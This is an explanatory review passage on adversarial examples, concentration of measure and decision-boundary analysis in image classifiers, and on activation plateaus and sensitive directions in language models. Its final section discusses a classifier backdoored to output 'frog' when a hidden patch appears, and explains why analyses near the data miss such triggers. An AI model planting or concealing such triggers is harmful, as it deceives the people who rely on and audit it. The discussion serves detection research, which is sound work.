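*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched among sets built from rectangular boxes or balls. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among half-spaces, such as the set of all images above a certain average brightness. The table shows the share of test images in the error region before and after expansion, with a limit on how much each pixel value can change.

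| Data | Limit per value | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The half-space results are much closer to the best possible value, since expanding an error region can't make it smaller. Prescott and colleagues checked their method on Gaussian noise, where the theoretical answer is 84.13 per cent. They got 84.18 per cent, while the method based on boxes found no useful region.

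Trained networks do far worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose error rate rose from 12.7 per cent to 53 per cent under attack at 8/255. Even their looser method found a region with a similar initial error that expanded to only 29 per cent.

The contrast with noise is clearest for Euclidean distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues expanded a region containing 5.14 per cent of CIFAR-10 images by a distance of 0.49, and it then contained 5.83 per cent. In uniform noise, the same expansion would increase any region of that size to at least 34 per cent. The theorems about uniform noise therefore apply poorly to photographs.

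Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration of the data isn't the only reason networks are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues conclude that, for the image sets they tested, it isn't the main reason either. That seems right, but their error regions are convenient shapes, and no real classifier makes all its mistakes on one side of a flat boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this by requiring error regions to contain images with uncertain labels, as the errors of real classifiers tend to. This lowered the estimated limit on robustness in every setting tested, so the unrestricted estimates are probably too optimistic.

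### Raising the resolution of the same images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing them with ImageNet changes the subject matter along with n. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used three image sets:

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
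- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 AI-generated images. The task is to say which of ten image generators made each one.

The experiments used separate networks for images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. The 192 networks covered four architectures and four training regimes (no defence, adversarial training, and two kinds of image clean-up before classification).

They first tested localisation, at the lower resolutions of 32 to 96 pixels. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most. They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, so that the volume is e^(−λn). Average λ rose with resolution, from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially in n. For an average VegSeed class, it fell from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷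 at 32 pixels to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ at 96 pixels.

The exact values are uncertain because they depend on altered copies of the original images. A box needs more images than coordinates to have any volume, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered the originals to create at least 30,000 images per class. Much of the shrinkage is also common to all images, since a box around the whole VegSeed set had a λ of 0.43 at 32 pixels and 2.31 at 96. The measurements show that the images are localised, but not that the classes are well separated, which a robust classifier would also need.

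With localisation on this scale, the theorem with U gives no guarantee. Let γ = ε²/n be the mean squared change per pixel value. The bound becomes useful only when γ exceeds about λ/π, which is 0.25 for an average VegSeed class at 32 pixels. That is larger than the mean squared difference between two independent noise images, which is 0.17, and far larger than the γ of successful attacks, which was typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶.

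The theory no longer gave a prediction, so they attacked the networks. Their attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. For each network, they recorded the γ at which 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The next table gives this γ for the most robust network at each resolution, along with the corresponding Euclidean length √(nγ).

| Image set | γ at 64 pixels | γ at 400 pixels | Reduction in γ | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
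|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

By this measure, adversarial examples became easier to make as n grew, in all three sets and at every success rate. For ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change per value was less than half a brightness step on a 255-step scale. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

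"Easier" here means a smaller change per pixel value. The Euclidean length of the perturbation was greater at 400 pixels than at 64, but it grew much less than the cube's diagonal, which became 6.25 times as long. If robustness had followed the rule for enlarged MNIST digits, γ would have stayed the same. If the Euclidean length had stayed the same, γ would have fallen 39-fold. The measurements lie between these two cases.

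Higher resolution also improved accuracy on unperturbed images, so a high-resolution network could still classify more images correctly than a low-resolution one when the perturbations were very small.

### Attacks that aim for a chosen label

An attacker who wants a photograph of pizza to become "macarons" has a harder task than one who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that, in theory, the extra difficulty becomes negligible as n grows. Suppose every label covers at least a fraction V of the cube. Reaching a chosen label then takes at most an extra distance of

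√(ln(1/V)/π)

beyond the ε in the bound for any wrong label. For V = 0.01, this is 1.2, whatever the value of n. If γ stays fixed, ε grows in proportion to √n, so the extra 1.2 matters less and less.

The theorem also requires U to stay bounded, which the paper's own localisation results contradict. The paper treats the assumption about V as reasonable for a fixed number of classes, but in the noise experiments DenseNet labelled all the uniform noise images Bird, so its other labels may cover almost none of the input space. However, the extra distance depends only weakly on V, and is 8.6 even for V = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

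In the experiments, the absolute gap in γ between targeted and untargeted attacks was smaller at higher resolution in all three sets. For VegSeed it fell from 1.88 × 10⁻³ to 5.39 × 10⁻⁵. Part of this is automatic, because γ itself fell. The ratio of targeted to untargeted γ, averaged over target labels, is more informative:

| Image set | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
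| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The ratio fell for the two sets of photographs but ended higher than it began for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that numerical fluctuations affect the ratio when perturbations are this small. For the hardest target label, the ratio fell from 6.25 to 3.15 for VegSeed and from 5.46 to 4.41 for Food-30, and barely changed for ResynthDB. Reaching a chosen label was therefore never very difficult, but the evidence that its relative difficulty vanishes is mixed.

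### Why higher resolution makes attacks easier

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images, or something about neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

One of their results suggests that the size of the network's input doesn't fully explain the fall in γ. Their classifier based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it. Its input size was therefore the same at all four resolutions, but its γ on Food-30 without any defence still fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷. The finer detail in the images or the resizing itself must have contributed.

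Training offers another possible explanation. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector only by a combination of training images. If those images all lie in a flat subspace, the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. The network then responds to perturbations in directions that its training never covered, and a higher resolution can add more of these directions. However, real photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and Salvatore and colleagues point to evidence that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, which untrained directions can't explain.

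### Noise tests and worst-case tests

A classifier can be accurate under random noise and still be easy to attack. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph is 0.25 from a flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value has a length of about 2.8, eleven times that distance, but it changes the label only about three times in ten million. A test with 10,000 noisy copies would almost certainly show no errors.

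The error rate under Gaussian noise limits how far a typical noisy copy of an input can be from an error. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction q of the copies are misclassified, a flat boundary would be σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − q) from the input, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and q = 1 per cent, this distance is 0.23. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within this distance of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

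*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this formula's predictions with attacks on real networks. In one example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. In another, the formula predicted an error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The paper also finds that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved robustness to small perturbations mainly by lowering the error rate in Gaussian noise.

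A high error rate under noise implies that there are errors close to the original image, but a low error rate doesn't rule out nearby ones. A thin sliver of misclassified images right next to a photograph could have almost no effect on the error rate.

Testing the worst case therefore requires a search that follows the gradient. A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, but a failed search does not rule one out. The network may be so flat around the image that the gradient gives no direction, as happens when the softmax saturates. Shafahi and colleagues describe how stronger attacks broke a group of defences presented at a single conference in 2018. Certified bounds instead guarantee that no perturbation shorter than a stated length can change the label.

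Randomized smoothing provides a robustness bound for any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58. In practice we estimate p from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

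The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original network. Averaging makes each label's probability smooth, with K at most 0.4/σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.25. The lemma keeps 99 per cent of noise images within 0.05 of the median only if K is at most 0.049, which would require a σ of about 8. That is eight times the full brightness range, and no photograph would be recognisable under that much noise.

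Smoothing also doesn't use information about where the data lies. On MNIST, Pal and colleagues built a certified classifier that assumes each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace. Their classifier withstood some perturbations that randomized smoothing couldn't certify, and smoothing certified others that their classifier couldn't, so they combined the two.

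## Where interpretability analyses should look

Because their plots of random slices were nearly flat, Somepalli and colleagues recommend using data slices, which are planes through three images, to see the structure that training creates. The idea comes from mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Researchers working on mixup had observed that decision boundaries have structure between training images as well as near them, so a data slice should contain boundaries worth examining. The person plotting the slice can also choose which classes appear at its corners.

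### Whether the boundaries are repeatable

If the boundaries on data slices were accidents of a single training run, they would reveal little about what a network learns. Somepalli and colleagues tested this with a reproducibility score, which compares two trained networks:

1. Draw 500 triplets of training images at random.
2. On the plane through each triplet, have both networks label the same 2,500 points.
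3. Calculate the share of these 1.25 million points on which the two labels agree.

The table gives the average score for separate training runs of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is an addition to the optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
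| VGG-19 | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| ViT | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |

Two unrelated labellings of a plane divided equally among three classes would agree on a third of the points, so all these scores are well above chance. Some agreement is expected because both networks have learned the labels of the three photographs at the corners. But accuracy doesn't fully determine the score, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT under SGD but less reproducible.

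The scores also differ by architecture. Convolutional networks had very similar regions, with or without skip connections, and the widest one tested was the most reproducible. The regions of ViT, MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. When Somepalli and colleagues trained one network to imitate another's outputs, the imitator's regions were nearly always closer to its teacher's than were those of a normally trained network with the imitator's architecture.

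The same score would be almost meaningless on noise slices. Two networks would score close to 100 per cent if both labelled all noise "bird", and close to 0 if one labelled it all "bird" and the other "cat", regardless of where their decision boundaries lie between photographs.

### Fragments at the interpolation threshold

Data slices also revealed something that test accuracy alone could not. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at many widths, with 20 per cent of the training labels deliberately wrong. Test error fell, rose to a peak at a width of 10 filters, then fell again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, where a network is only just large enough to fit its training data. (The standard ResNet-18 has a width of 64.)

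They counted the connected regions on each data slice and averaged the counts over 1,000 triplets. This fragmentation score peaked sharply at the same threshold. Reproducibility dropped there too, so the fragments were in different places after each training run. With correct labels, test error had no pronounced second peak, but the fragmentation score still had a small peak at a width of about 7.

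The extra error could plausibly come from an island of wrong labels around each mislabelled image, or from boundaries that are unstable everywhere. To distinguish these causes, Somepalli and colleagues started at 5,000 images and measured how far they could move in ten random directions before the label changed. Above a width of 10, this distance grew even for the mislabelled images. The islands were therefore getting larger while test error fell, which suggests that instability was the main cause.

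Random directions were useful in this experiment because each line started at a training image. By the √n rule, longer distances to a boundary along such lines suggest that the nearest boundary is also further from the image.

### Blends of photographs

Only three points on a data slice are certain to be real photographs. An equal blend of a frog, a truck and a ship is an image that a camera would not normally produce. Like a blend of noise images, it usually has lower contrast than the original images. A boundary in the middle of the plot therefore shows how the network classifies blends of two or three photographs, which may have little to do with how it classifies single photographs.

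Somepalli and colleagues compared the decision regions of networks trained with and without mixup, which trains a network on blends of images. The regions agreed on 77.4 per cent of points for ResNet-18 and 80.8 per cent for ViT, and the plots looked only slightly different. The regions therefore don't depend heavily on whether the network has seen blends before, although this doesn't make the blends any more realistic.

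Regions that look separate on a plane can also be joined just outside it. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took two photographs that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, confidently labelled jackfruit. The loss rose to a peak on the straight line between them. They then adjusted the image at the peak, moving only at right angles to the line, until the network again confidently labelled it jackfruit. The largest change to any pixel was between 1 and 5 per cent of the image's largest pixel value. The straight segments connecting the adjusted image to the two photographs had almost no loss along their whole length.

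So a high fragmentation score doesn't prove that a class consists of many disconnected pieces in the full input space. It still allows a fair comparison between networks evaluated on the same planes.

### Exact boundaries with SplineCam

A grid of 2,500 points can miss any region narrower than the gap between points. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid the grid by computing the boundary exactly. Their method works for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise linear parts:

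1. Choose a polygon on a plane in input space, for example one around three photographs.
2. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line. Cut the polygon along all these lines.
3. Inside each piece, the first layer is now a fixed linear function (plus a constant), so the second-layer units also switch along straight lines. Cut each piece again.
4. Continue to the last layer. In every final piece the logits are linear, so the boundary between two classes is a straight segment.

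For a small convolutional network that distinguished tabby cats from Egyptian cats, three such slices contained between 60,455 and 119,895 pieces, and finding them took between 5 and 14 minutes per slice. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 pieces took about seven minutes. The method doesn't cover standard transformers, because the softmax in their attention layers isn't piecewise linear.

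Every point on an exact decision boundary can be turned back into an image. Humayun and colleagues sampled the boundary between 2 and 3 on a slice through MNIST digits and found images that plainly looked like a 3, so the boundary was in the wrong place. A coloured plot could not have shown this. The samples are still blends of the images that define the slice.

Humayun and colleagues also compared small, randomly oriented squares around 25 training images, 25 test images and 5 random locations, using convolutional networks of three widths trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the data, the linear pieces were smaller around the images than around the random locations at every width. In the narrowest network, training had also shrunk the pieces at the random locations considerably. Training therefore does change the function there, although the comparison included only five such locations.

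This seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues' finding that hidden units switched less often near MNIST digits than far from them. But they studied fully connected networks, while convolutional networks reuse each filter across the image, which produces many more pieces. On the same Fashion-MNIST slice, Humayun and colleagues counted 28,222 pieces for a convolutional network and 1,364 for a slightly larger fully connected one. Whether the pieces are smaller near the data may therefore depend on the architecture and the task.

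The location of a slice mattered more than its orientation. Humayun and colleagues tried 20 random orientations of a small square around each of five TinyImageNet photographs and measured the pieces into which the network divided each square. The average piece size varied about ten times less between orientations than individual sizes varied within a square. One slice may therefore be enough to estimate how finely a network divides a neighbourhood, but not to find the nearest decision boundary, because the squares were only about 0.07 units wide.

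### Measuring the amount of boundary

Burfitt and colleagues replace the plot with a number. They draw random points from a region of input space and use a one-step adversarial attack to test whether each has a boundary within a small distance ε. For small ε, the share of points that do is proportional to the volume of the boundary in that region, meaning its (n − 1)-dimensional surface area. They propose three regions to sample:

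- **The whole cube**, which includes every possible image.
- **Boxes around training images**, in which each pixel value can change by up to a fixed amount.
- **Boxes around boundary points between classes.** To find these points, they repeatedly halve the line between two training images with different labels.

They measured all three but left the whole-cube values out of their main results because noise made them less informative. Some of the noise comes from the attack, which fails where gradients vanish far from the data. Sampling rare events adds more. If one point in 10,000 were close enough to a boundary, their 100,000 samples would contain about ten such points, give or take three, which is too imprecise to compare similar networks.

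The other two measures gave clearer results when Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. They trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0 to 0.5. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was smallest at rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3. The boundary volume between classes generally increased with dropout, so a network can have less boundary around its training images and more between classes.

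For fully connected networks, the pattern changed with the dataset and even with the optimiser. Burfitt and colleagues report that the best accuracy coincided with a turning point in one of the two measures. This is weak evidence, because two noisy curves have several turning points to choose from.

Concentration of measure also affects sampling near the data. In a box that lets each value of a CIFAR-10 photograph change by up to 0.2, a typical random point is about 6.4 units from the original, so nearly all the samples are visibly noisy. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, Burfitt and colleagues had to reduce the limit to 0.05 to get clean results, which reduces the typical distance to 1.6.

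### Random directions inside language models

The choice between random and data-based slices also arises inside a network. A transformer language model keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of text. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, and the vector's value at a given layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, each of these activations has 768 numbers.

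Many interpretability researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which they call features. They often find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One way to test whether the model uses a direction is to push an activation along it and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, usually with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Researchers then compare this change with the change from pushing along random directions.

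That comparison can mislead. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This looked like a serious defect in SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about two million tokens with three kinds of random direction:

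- **Isotropic** directions are equally likely to point anywhere.
- **Covariance-matched** directions are differences between two artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.
- **Real mixtures** are differences between two unrelated real activations.

Isotropic directions changed the predictions least. SAE reconstructions and covariance-matched directions changed them much more, and by about the same amount at layer 6, although the match varied from layer to layer. Most of the supposed defect in SAE reconstructions came from comparing them with isotropic directions.

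SAE features also had more effect than isotropic directions, but not always more than covariance-matched ones. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer directions per activation, had more effect. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's predictions, did no better than ordinary ones.

A simple model explains why isotropic directions are weak. Suppose the response to a small push v is vᵀAv for some matrix A, whose eigenvalues measure the sensitivity along perpendicular directions. The average response to a random push of length one is the average eigenvalue. If 50 of GPT-2's 768 directions matter equally and the rest don't matter, a random push has about a quarter of its length in those 50 directions, so it must be about four times as long as a push entirely within them to have the same effect.

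Concentration of measure explains why nearly all random directions in this model have about the same small effect. The effect is small partly because the model is more sensitive to some directions than others. If all the eigenvalues were equal, a random push would have as much effect as any other. Covariance-matched directions have larger effects because the model tends to be more sensitive in the directions where its activations vary more.

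### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations from GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. The predictions barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but they changed immediately when the starting point was an artificial activation with matching mean and covariance. Uneven sensitivity can't explain this difference. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

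A flat area around real activations is almost the reverse of the image plots, where the flat areas are far from the data. Concentration would make outputs similar across most random activations, but it doesn't explain a special flat area around real ones. Predictions changed as soon as Heimersheim and Mendel moved away from an artificial activation, so the model evidently isn't smooth enough for the concentration argument to apply here.

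In the same report, Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than pushes towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim later traced much of this difference to a flaw in the design. Both kinds of push subtracted part of the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Jack Lindsey's related finding that removing an SAE feature affected the model significantly more than doubling it did. Heimersheim has since added a note expressing less confidence in the result about directions. The correction doesn't affect the plateau finding, because the plateau test applied the same random pushes to both kinds of activation.

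*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) plots planes through three real activations after the first layer of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training checkpoints. These planes are the equivalent of data slices. With random starting weights, the output changed gradually across the plane. As training progressed, the plane separated into solid regions with increasingly sharp borders.

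The same trend appeared on lines between 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, and the transitions were also sharper in larger models. Concentration can't explain the change during training, because the dimension of the space stayed the same. A line between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one border, while hundreds or thousands of internal units switched on or off. Counting linear pieces, as SplineCam does, would therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct behaviours along the line.

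Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the plateaus. They moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's while holding some components' outputs fixed. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect. Fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks, the small fully connected networks in each layer, removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original.

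The plateaus also became flatter, and the borders sharper, with every additional layer between the push and the measurement. Applying a gentle curve repeatedly has this effect, without any high-dimensional geometry. Suppose x is a position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and each layer maps x to 3x² − 2x³. This curve is flat at both ends and has a slope of 1.5 in the middle. After five layers, the slope in the middle is 7.6, and a point that started 40 per cent of the way along ends up 3 per cent of the way along.

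### Features and their mixtures

One theory is that the plateaus result from error correction. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions (superposition). The features then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress small disturbances while still responding to real signals. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one feature than to an equally strong push spread over several.

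Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated early activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then fitted the curve

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the components of the push along the two directions, each divided by the size of push that reaches the threshold alone. If p is 2, the curve is a circle and mixtures work as well as pure directions. A larger p means that mixtures need a stronger push.

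| Kind of direction, Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (such as "he" prompts minus "she" prompts) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO (found by maximising the downstream change) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Averaged differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
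| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

At p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent stronger than a pure direction. The true features may have a higher p, because the tested directions only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

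The effect is small, but it helps to separate the explanations. Any response that depends only on vᵀAv has p = 2 for every pair of directions, however uneven the eigenvalues are. Concentration and uneven sensitivity can therefore explain the random directions in the table, but not the contrastive or SAE ones, which error correction fits better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other causes of the plateaus that their experiments don't rule out, such as a learned robustness unrelated to superposition, or a mechanism that returns slightly displaced activations to the region where real ones lie.

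### What stays hidden near the data

Analyses that stay near the data can miss some of the behaviour that matters most for safety, because it may occur only on inputs that no dataset contains. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to return "frog" whenever a particular 3 × 3 patch of colours appears in one corner. A plane through three clean photographs contains only their blends, so the patch almost certainly appears nowhere on it. Random noise is also very unlikely to contain the patch, which has 27 values. The probability that a noise image has all of them within 0.1 of the target is at most about 10⁻¹⁹.

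Su and colleagues' method for finding planted triggers works only if the attack also changed the decision regions on planes through triplets of clean photographs. If a trigger left those regions unchanged, plotting more of these planes would not reveal it.

Finding such inputs requires a search that optimises for them. The subspace searches of Fort and colleagues showed how much this can matter for images, and the same is true of text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) reports a test on Pythia-12B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers. The test used 50 random directions at each of seven layers, with a search for prompts that aligned the activation with each one. The optimised prompts consistently reached alignments that 1,024 random prompts did not, although the middle layers were harder to influence.

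Optimised search finds whatever maximises the target, whether or not that is what the researchers wanted. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p, hoping to discover features automatically, but they found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. Search results therefore need checking against real data.

Data slices are useful for that check because they can show that two inputs with the same confident label have very different surroundings. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 lines, each joining two ImageNet photographs of the same class, with 5,000 lines that each joined a photograph to an adversarial image the network put in the same class. Between photographs, the loss typically rose only 0.47 above the higher of its two endpoint values, which lowers the probability of the class by about 37 per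 cent. Between a photograph and an adversarial image, it typically rose by 5.30, which divides that probability by about 200.

Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to detect adversarial images, combining the loss along a line to a reference photograph with the network's logits. On CIFAR-10, their detector correctly classified 93.7 per cent of images in a test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best of five existing detectors. Against a much simpler one-step attack, it reached 69.8 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best alternative. It also needs a suspicious image to test, so it can't replace the search for one.
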